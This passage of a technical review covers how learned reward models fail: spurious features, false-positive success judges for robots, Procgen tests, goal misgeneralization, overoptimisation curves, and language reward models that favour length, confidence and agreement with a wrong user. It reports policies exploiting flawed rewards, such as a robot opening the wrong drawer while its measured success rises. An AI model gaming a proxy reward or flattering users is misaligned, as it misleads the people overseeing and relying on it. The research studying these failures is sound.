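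where $L^e$ is the classification loss in that setting, $w$ rescales the discriminator's output and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the output is already scaled correctly in every setting, changing $w$ slightly doesn't help and the penalty is zero. If the discriminator relies on a feature that identifies the expert well in one setting and badly in another, at least one setting would do better with a different $w$, and the penalty is positive.

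This requires data from several settings. Ovinnikov and Buhmann suggest pooling demonstrations from different sources or keeping data from earlier versions of the agent's policy. Neither would help if the gripper were dark in every demonstration and light in all the agent's data, because colour would identify the expert perfectly in every setting. Demonstrations from robots with grippers of various colours might solve the problem, but they would also provide extra information about what is irrelevant. The regulariser is therefore consistent with Żołna and colleagues' argument.

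Its results are also mixed. With one reinforcement learning algorithm, it raised GAIL's average return on all four simulated walking robots, for example from 2,163 to 4,291 on a four-legged robot. With another algorithm, an ordinary smoothness penalty beat it on one of the robots, 4,118 to 2,788. In a simple navigation task with two discriminator updates per round, GAIL scored −22,320 without the regulariser and between −27,169 and −32,413 with it, although Ovinnikov and Buhmann describe the effect in that task as consistently positive. They did not test images or add a known spurious feature to the walking tasks, so the gains on those tasks could come from generally more stable training.

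### Success classifiers

Another option is to train a classifier to recognise a finished task. In *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, the reward is $\log p(e\mid s)$, where $p(e\mid s)$ is the classifier's probability that observation $s$ shows success.

The classifier learns from examples of success and failure, but the agent may find states that resemble neither. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), a policy can exploit the classifier by reaching such states, unless the failure examples cover the whole state space. The paper's solution is to have a user label a modest number of states during training.

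*SERL* also describes an automatic method, VICE, which adds every state the agent visits to the training data as a failure and then updates the classifier. This removes the reward from states that fool the classifier. But as *SERL* notes, it also makes the classifier a discriminator. VICE labels the agent's real successes as failures too, so the reward for success can fade, as it does in GAIL.

A classifier makes a false positive when it rewards a failure and a false negative when it misses a success. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) compared the two by flipping rewards at random. Performance fell sharply as false positives increased, while false negatives did much less harm. An agent can still learn the task, only more slowly, if the classifier misses some of its successes, but it has nothing to learn from if the classifier misses them all. Random flips probably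 understate the danger of false positives, because a learned classifier tends to make the same mistake every time, so the agent can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input, so it can judge a video of a robot against a written instruction without training on the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used an open model with 8 billion parameters to judge whether a simulated robot had put a can in its place. On clips from three demonstrations, the model recognised every success but reported success in 26.1% of the clips where the task was unfinished, often as soon as the robot had picked up the object. An agent trained on such judgements to fit a nut onto a peg collected more and more reward without ever succeeding.

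Gumbsch and colleagues then had a second VLM rewrite the instruction repeatedly, and kept the versions that made fewer mistakes on the demonstrations. They gave false positives 100 times as much weight as false negatives. The final instruction for the can had no false positives but missed 31.2% of successes, and agents trained with it did much better, as expected from the experiment with random flips. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to the rate with a hand-written reward.

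The zero false positives were measured on the same clips used to select the instruction. Those clips all came from successful demonstrations, stopped at different points, so they don't test how the VLM would judge a robot that placed the wrong object. *VLAW* (2026) makes a VLM stricter in a simpler way, by counting an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled trajectories.

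*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model rated the robot's progress from 1 to 5. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69 points on average. RoboReward 8B, a smaller model that Lee and colleagues trained for this task, was off by 0.67.

Most robot datasets contain mainly successes, so Lee and colleagues made failures by pairing successful videos with instructions for something else and by cutting videos short. Without these examples, the average error of a 4-billion-parameter version rose from 0.85 to 1.45. They also trained real robots with different rewards and measured success over 20 trials per task:

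| Reward | Place toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The more accurate reward model also gave the better policy here. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on held-out data and the performance of the trained policy. This differs from Tien and colleagues' finding with preferences, though the simulated comparison included an untrained model and early stages of training. Held-out accuracy can distinguish poor reward models from decent ones but still fail to rank the decent ones correctly.

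The wording of the instruction can also act as a spurious feature. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, showed models the same video with several instructions that meant the same thing. When the rewording switched between describing the action and describing the goal, GPT-5.1 rated 30% of videos as a failure under one wording and a success under another. The figure was 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11% for RoboReward 8B. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Training an agent with a single instruction doesn't expose the contradiction, but whether the agent's failures earn a reward may still depend on how that instruction is worded.

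### Opening the wrong drawer

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Robometer* that RoboReward often gives the maximum score to a robot that does something unrelated to the instruction, such as picking up the wrong object, and that training then reinforces this behaviour. Their own reward model, also called Robometer, learned from over a million trajectories, including many failures. In training on a real robot, it raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward.

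Robometer turned out to have a similar problem. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers and counted how often it opened the upper drawer instead. The table shows the change during training, in percentage points:

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer, task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
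| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Someone who monitored only the success rate would have concluded training was going well. The error also carried over to a real robot, where policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% before training and 10% for policies trained on the true reward.

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common because Robometer scored them well above the average attempt. Before training, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while all attempts together averaged only 0.32 because most achieved little. Under weak KL-regularised optimisation, the logarithm of an outcome's frequency grows at a rate proportional to its average score minus the overall average. These differences are 0.32 and 0.29, so the two outcomes should grow at almost the same relative rate. Training can therefore make wrong-drawer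 failures more common even when the reward model scores them below successes, as long as it scores them above the robot's other behaviour.

In the same comparison, Robometer scores a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. It looked accurate because wrong-drawer attempts are a small share of all failures.

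In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and not a similar one beside it. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so it could stack the wrong cube instead of the right one. In one arrangement, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and right ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common, and the share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, they predicted no increase, and wrong stacks disappeared.

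Robometer's training data included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but the instruction came from a different task. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

They also corrected the reward without new labels. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earned no extra reward, because the drawer appeared not to have moved. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true reward. The method requires a simulator that can move the objects back. A simpler rule, which set the reward to zero whenever an unmentioned object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the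 other drawers.

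## Procedurally generated environments as a test of reward models

Luo and colleagues could correct Robometer's reward because their simulator let them put objects back in place and score the scene again. A game that generates its own levels allows a similar but less targeted test. The layout and objects change every episode, so a reward model that relies on a particular layout should make mistakes that experimenters can count.

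### What a fixed game hides

Many early experiments on learned rewards used Atari games, which repeat the same levels in the same order. In these games, many features predict the score. The tenth screen always comes after the ninth, so anything that identifies the tenth screen, such as the colour of a wall, shows that the player has done well so far. A reward model that relies on these clues can still rank unseen clips correctly, because those clips show the same screens. Michaud and colleagues found that learned rewards often rely on accidental aspects of their environment.

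*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) measured how much training on a fixed sequence of levels can hide a failure to generalize, although it tested policies and not reward models. Each agent began at the first level, advanced when it completed a level, and returned to the start after any failure. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Tests on randomly drawn levels then showed that they had learned almost nothing about how to play the game in general.

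A reward model can be tested the same way, by fitting it to recordings from one set of levels and checking how well it ranks recordings from others. This can reveal that the model has memorised its training levels. Some errors appear only when a policy is optimised against the model, so the experimenter should also train a new policy on the frozen model in fresh levels and measure the policy's true return.

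### How many levels it takes

Cobbe and colleagues built the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 arcade-style games, to measure how well agents generalise. In each game, a program uses a number called a seed to generate a level, including the layout, the images for the objects, and where and when enemies appear. The same seed always gives the same level, so researchers can train agents on 500 seeds and test them on others. The agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image.

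Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, for 200 million steps, and then tested them on new levels. In almost every game, the agents overfitted strongly when the training set was small. Closing the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved performance on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think that the easier levels act as a curriculum for the harder ones.

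OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* reports similar numbers for an earlier version of CoinRun, one of the 16 games. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Agents overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels and still overfitted somewhat with 16,000. The best agent played about two million levels, never the same one twice. In a simple maze game, a sizeable gap between training and test performance remained even with 20,000 training levels.

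These numbers are large compared with the datasets used in reward learning. T-REX used about a dozen demonstrations, which would cover at most about a dozen levels at one level each. But a reward model might need fewer levels than a policy, since it only has to recognise good play. The Procgen results are a reason to test reward models on new levels, but they don't establish how many levels a reward model needs.

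### What the generator leaves fixed

New levels break a correlation between two features only if the generator varies those features independently. CoinRun's generator draws a new layout for every seed but always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so an agent at the coin is also at the right-hand end in every level. Someone has to change the generator to find out whether a reward model rewards reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end, and they will do so only if they suspect that the coin's position matters.

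The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley (CHAI, 2020) announced MAGICAL, a benchmark by Toyer, Shah, Critch and Russell that is built around such changes. It evaluates imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning in situations that differ systematically from the one in the demonstrations. Earlier benchmarks tested agents only in the setting where the demonstrator had acted.

### T-REX on four generated games

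At the 2020 AI Safety Camp, a programme for early-career researchers, Makiievskyi and colleagues tested whether T-REX works on Procgen. Their draft is unfinished and unreviewed, with placeholders for graphs and almost no numerical results. It is therefore weak evidence, but it describes two notable failures.

The team chose four games. In CoinRun, the player has to reach the coin, and in FruitBot, the player has to collect fruit and avoid other items, such as eggs and ice cream. StarPilot is a side-scrolling shooter. In BigFish, a small fish grows by eating other fish.

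For each game, they trained an agent on the true reward and saved copies of it during training. They then recorded 2,000 demonstrations, each on a different level and played by a randomly chosen copy, so the quality of play varied widely. They set aside 500 demonstrations for testing and trained reward models on between 9 and 1,000 of the rest, with five runs for each training set size.

The reward models were fairly good at telling which of two snippets came from the better demonstration. But the correlation between the learned and true rewards was erratic and sometimes strongly negative, and the few policies trained on the learned rewards did very badly.

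When the researchers plotted the learned rewards over the course of a demonstration, they kept finding a U shape, with negative rewards at the beginning and higher ones as time went on. They concluded that the rule "later is better" could account for the model's performance, and that the model had learned almost nothing else about the game.

Such a rule can be quite accurate in games where better players last longer. Suppose a poor demonstration lasts 100 steps and a good one lasts 500. If the snippets start at random times, the one from the good demonstration starts later 90% of the time. A reward that depends only on the time step therefore matches T-REX's labels on 90% of these pairs. The team suspected that T-REX agents in the original experiments had also learned little more than to survive longer. Survival time correlates with a high score in those games but not in FruitBot.

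It is less clear how the network could estimate the time in a level it had never processed. The team mainly suspected the background, because Procgen reuses a fixed number of background images. If the visible part of the image shifts as the player advances, a network that has learned these images could estimate how far the player has come. The researchers had not yet found a way to remove the backgrounds and check. If they were right, the generator left another correlation intact, since the 2,000 levels differed in layout but shared their backgrounds.

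The second failure concerned penalties. The team replaced the snippet labels with each snippet's true reward, which T-REX would not normally have. This made the learned rewards much better in several games, so inaccurate labels had probably caused much of the trouble. In FruitBot, the predicted reward now rose whenever the player collected fruit. But it didn't change when the player lost points by hitting something else, which is an example of a missing reward.

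One possible explanation is that trained agents avoid the penalised items, so the demonstrations contain few collisions. This didn't satisfy the researchers, because they had deliberately included poor demonstrations, many with negative rewards. Adding more of them didn't help in preliminary experiments. The researchers couldn't rule out a programming error.

The draft also lacks the comparison that would show whether the generated levels caused the failure. The team had begun to arrange Procgen levels in a fixed sequence, as in Atari, but had no solid results, so it's still possible that their version of T-REX would have failed on a fixed game too.

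### Planting the correlation

Chen and colleagues avoided much of this guesswork by putting known spurious features into their environments. Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, consists of six small grid tasks:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Planted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reach the goal square | Water is calm at the goal |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Reach the goal while obstacles appear at random | Water is calm at the goal |
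| Lava | Reach the goal through a gap in a row of lava | Water is calm at the goal |
| Lava-Position | As above | Goal is usually in one particular place |
| Go to Door | Stand next to the goal door, one of four | Goal door is usually in the upper wall |
| Fetch | Pick up a key | Keys are usually yellow, other objects usually not |

The first three tasks use the rippling glass of water. Their training and test environments are identical, so the error appears only because the new agent behaves differently from the recorded ones. In the other three tasks, the planted correlation holds in 90% of training levels, but the feature varies freely in the test levels. In Fetch's test levels, for example, keys and other objects are equally likely to be any colour.

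Chen and colleagues took their recordings from three versions of an agent: almost random, intermediate, and expert. They allowed at most 10% of the recordings to have a low return, because failures are expensive in real applications, so real datasets contain few of them. The limit makes the tasks harder, since low-return recordings are more likely to show an agent standing still in the wrong place.

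### Asking about the right recordings

The paper also introduces a method for choosing which recordings to compare, called IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain). It works as follows:

1. Train a reward network that maintains a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Sampling from it gives several reward functions that are plausible given the labels so far.
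2. Find the recording whose rank would tell the most about which of these functions is right.
3. Ask a person to compare it with recordings that are already in order, until its place in the chain is clear. Recordings that are equally good share a place.
4. Derive further labels from its position. If it ranks above B, and B ranks above C, it must also rank above C.
5. Retrain the network on all the labels and repeat until the budget runs out.

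In the second step, IMPEC estimates the information gain

$$I = H(\theta \mid T, \xi) - H(\theta \mid \psi, T, \xi)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $T$ for the existing chain, $\xi$ for the new recording and $\psi$ for its rank. $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose that only two reward functions remain and are equally likely. One rewards reaching the goal and the other rewards calm water. Both put a recording of an agent that walks to the goal and stops at the top of the chain, so asking about it gains nothing. They disagree completely about an agent that stands still in a corner, so its rank settles the question, and the gain is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. IMPEC would ask about the second recording. It can only do this, however, if the dataset contains such a recording.

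Because the chain is ordered, a binary search needs only about five comparisons to place a recording among 30 others, and its place then implies a label for each of the 30 pairs it forms with them. But one wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place and produce many wrong labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to noise, and they kept the noise in their experiments fairly low.

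They compared it with standard preference learning and with two earlier methods for choosing comparisons. Each method got 300 comparisons on the simpler tasks, and 600 on Lava-Position and Go to Door. The table gives the average true return and standard deviation over five runs, and the last column compares IMPEC with the standard method:

| Task | Standard | Pairwise information gain | Volume removal | IMPEC | p-value |
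|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 7.33 ± 9.98 | 14.66 ± 8.41 | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 5.34 ± 6.75 | 4.06 ± 6.03 | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 13.33 ± 8.35 | 9.75 ± 9.39 | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 3.60 ± 1.52 | 4.66 ± 2.53 | 7.21 ± 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 9.93 ± 2.47 | 10.80 ± 1.51 | 11.52 ± 1.17 | 0.26 |
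| Go to Door | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 1.68 ± 0.71 | 1.67 ± 0.53 | 0.37 |

The p-value is the probability of an advantage at least this large if IMPEC were no better than the standard method. Only Lava-Position has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper's main text gives the p-values as 0.1 or less, but the complete list in the appendix includes 0.26 for Fetch and 0.37 for Go to Door, where every method did badly.

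Chen and colleagues explain that the methods differ mainly in how many of the five runs end up rewarding the spurious feature, which fits the large standard deviations. The same method can therefore learn the right reward in one run and the wrong one in the next, so a single successful run is poor evidence that a reward model is sound.

In a further experiment with 25 runs per method, a run counted as a failure if the final policy had an average return of 10 or less. The standard method failed 6 times and IMPEC twice (p = 0.082). IMPEC failed 3 times without the derived labels, 4 times when it picked recordings at random, and 6 times without the chain. These counts are too small to show which part of IMPEC matters most.

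The standard method needed 1,500 comparisons, five times as many as IMPEC used, to match the consistency of IMPEC's results. With 900, it still failed in some runs.

### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

The best-known experiments on generated levels concern goal misgeneralization, in which the policy learns the wrong goal even though the training reward is correct. They don't test reward models directly, but they show how much the levels must vary to break a correlation.

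Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun with a reward of 10 for the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents did this far less often when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, and randomising more levels reduced it further.

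Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, which was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. A maze required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within a region near the corner and increased the size of that region from 1 to 16. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a clue until the region was quite large.

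A generator can also keep the ratio between two kinds of object fixed. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a game where they earned a reward for opening chests and needed a separate key for each one. The game had twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in testing. In testing, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

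Counting successes can make such a failure look like partial competence. In *CoinRun*, an agent trained with the coin at the end of each level got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right, at random, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at avoiding obstacles.

The paper then turns this into a reward learning problem. Its algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), first learned from training levels which situations earned a reward. It then collected images, without reward information, from 50 levels where the coin was elsewhere. It used these to find two reward functions that fit the training data but disagreed on the new images. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person could choose the right function by looking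 at one image for each. After another 100,000 training steps with that function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two functions, without a human choice, got it in 65.42%.

A single answer was enough because the new levels separated the two features. However, ACE is a proprietary algorithm of Aligned AI, the company that led the work, so outsiders can't examine how it finds the two functions. This is also its only test in the paper.

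Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the closest thing in their experiment to a reward model. This network predicts future rewards and guides the policy's training. They measured its output on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned to value the wrong thing, even though the reward was correct.

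The policy had learned a different proxy from the critic. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the critic's output was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right. Although the two networks were trained together on the same correct reward, inspecting one would not have revealed the other's proxy.

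### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues tested which of two features an agent follows when the training data don't distinguish between them. They trained the agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same result in a simplified five-by-five maze.

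Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape generally influencing agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 agents to find objects of various colours and shapes in generated mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. The two experiments used different objects and images, so they don't contradict each other, but together they show that one can't assume in advance which of the two features a network will prefer.

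However, the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent using the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used to model human preferences. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first goal also persisted after training on the second, and reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the final preferences considerably. These agents learned from a correct reward, so it remains an open question whether a reward model trained first on a biased dataset and then on a corrected one would also retain the early bias.

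### Diverse levels and interpretable features

Varied levels may also make networks easier to inspect. According to the diversity hypothesis, interpretable features tend to arise in a network if, and only if, the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. For example, CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, and researchers who examined a CoinRun agent found interpretable features mainly in the layer that detects objects. The reasoning is that a network can memorise a few levels but has to learn general features to succeed on many, and general features are more likely to correspond to human concepts.

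To test this, the researchers trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels, which ranged in size from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two people then judged how many of eight features in each network were interpretable. For agents trained on 100 levels, they judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable, and the agents completed about 63% of new levels. For agents trained on 100,000 levels, the averages were 84% and 99%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they often disagreed with each other, so the researchers consider the hypothesis highly unproven.

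The network they examined, which was trained on only 100 levels, resembles the reward models from the AI Safety Camp. Its predicted reward increased smoothly over a level, as if it had memorised how many steps remained, and the features behind the prediction responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. This makes the camp team's suspicion about backgrounds more plausible, although the network was a critic trained on the true reward.

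Interpretable features don't guarantee that the network has learned the right goal. The agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels had a feature that clearly detected coins, and the coin raised its predicted reward. But when other researchers ran the same agent on levels with the coin in random places, it ignored the coin and ran to the end, collecting the coin only if it happened to bump into it on the way.

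## Spurious features in language reward models

Researchers can separate the coin from the end of the level by editing CoinRun's generator, but they have no such generator for written answers, where length, layout, tone and agreement with the user all vary along with quality. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined 700,000 comparisons from public preference datasets and found that the preferred answer was the longer one about 60% of the time. If the share were 80%, a reward model could reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens. A reward model can learn to favour bold type, bullet points and stock opening phrases in the same way. People who can't check an answer may also favour one that sounds sure or agrees with them.

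A policy trained on the reward model then uses these features far more than the training data did. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, start from a standard formula for the policy that maximises a reward $r$ under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 to any answer with a certain opening phrase, the phrase is unrelated to the rest of the score, and $\beta$ is 0.02. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of using the phrase by $e^5$, or about 148. If the phrase appears in 5% of the reference policy's answers, it appears in 89% of the optimised policy's answers. Yet a bonus of 0.1 may be too small to change many rankings on held-out data.

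### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of how the true reward changes as a language model optimises a learned one. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its output the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. Finally, they optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against the proxies.

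They used two methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

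Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty weight. $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak comes at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and returns to its starting value when $d$ is 5. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the height of the peak and the value of $d$ where it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

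Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could be optimised further against them before the gold score fell. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, though its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

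They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of fresh labels. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should be higher by $\beta d\log k$. This assumes the constants stay the same from stage to stage, and they didn't test it.

The gold reward is itself a learned model, so it may share biases with the proxies, and these curves don't show any difference between its scores and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. A correction for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it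 worse. The effect of dataset size is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied it without finding an explicit law.

### Target features and spoiler features

These curves measure the total damage but don't identify the features responsible. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tried to find them in a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 conversation pairs meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. They call these two the target features, and use "spoiler features" for those a reward model learns by accident, such as eloquence or a positive tone. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark which of 19 features, 17 of them spoilers, each conversation had.

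To measure how strongly the reward model rewards each feature, the researchers fitted a linear regression:

$$r(t_i)=\alpha_i+\sum_\tau \beta_\tau\,t_i(\tau)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if conversation $t_i$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ accounts for the effect of the prompt. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the feature imprint, which estimates how many points the feature adds when the other listed features stay the same.

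Revel and colleagues compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained without this dataset and one with it. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 without the dataset and 2.09 with it, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the dataset therefore moved the reward towards the targets but left a sizeable reward for eloquence. The regression can't prove that eloquence itself raises the reward, because it may have left out a feature that often occurs with eloquence. As a more direct test, they rewrote conversations in a more positive tone, and the reward model then disagreed with the human labels more often.

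The second model ranked 26% of the pairs in its own training data against the human label. Both models disagreed with the label on 18% of all pairs. On the other 8%, the first model had agreed with the label and training reversed the ranking. Some of the labels were probably wrong or ambiguous, so not every disagreement is a mistake by the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both models did, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did.

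### Five reward models in 2026

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether newer reward models still have these biases. Three of their five models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The other two were a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, so the researchers could change one feature and check whether the model still ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one.

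To test length, they took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, which averaged 171 words, and incorrect ones, which averaged 184. A language model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. To test confidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer. To test sycophancy, they took questions that the reward model got right, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and counted how often the model then scored the wrong answer highest.

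| Reward model | Accuracy, normal correct solution | Accuracy, padded correct solution | Accuracy lost when correct answer is hedged | Agreement with wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
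| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

DeBERTa can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, and its 83.7% comes almost entirely from the extra words. Developers curated the newer models' training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models now often score a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

Hedging lowered scores whether or not the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could identify the correct answer, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. A language model trained on such scores has almost no incentive to admit uncertainty.

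To test for order bias, Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A, B, C and D. DeBERTa's accuracy varied with position by a standard deviation of 15 to 28 percentage points, depending on the dataset. For the other models, the standard deviation ranged from 0.8 to 17.2 points. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a list, DeBERTa was most accurate when the correct option came last, while the other models were generally most accurate when it came first. The size of the effect depended heavily on the task. Skywork-Llama-8B had a gap of 24 points on mathematics and none on a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

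Fein and colleagues tested for style bias using 4,800 answers from 24 language models. For each answer, they computed how probable it was under each of ten language models, compared with the median of the other nine, and correlated the result with the reward. The average correlation was weak, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. They interpret this as a reward for familiar style. The evidence is weaker than for the other biases, because this test doesn't hold quality constant and text typical of a good model may simply be better.

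### Mechanistic reward shaping

Fein and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no retraining, which they call mechanistic reward shaping. It works on the vector $h$ that the network computes at the last token, just before the final layer turns it into a score:

1. Collect pairs of answers that differ in the unwanted feature, such as hedged and direct versions of the same answer.
2. Average the vectors of the answers with the feature, subtract the average for those without it, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction $p$.
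3. For each new answer, remove the part of $h$ that lies along this direction:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

4. Apply the original final layer to $h_{\text{new}}$.

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the component of $h$ along $p$ completely. For example, suppose $h=(3,4)$, $p=(0,1)$, and the final layer computes the first number plus half the second. This changes $h$ to $(3,0)$, so the score falls from 5 to 3. The removal also erases any useful information that the network stores along $p$. To correct several biases, one first makes their directions perpendicular.

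The method worked well for length and hedging:

| Reward model | Accuracy, padded solution, before → after | Accuracy lost to hedging, before → after |
|---|---|---|
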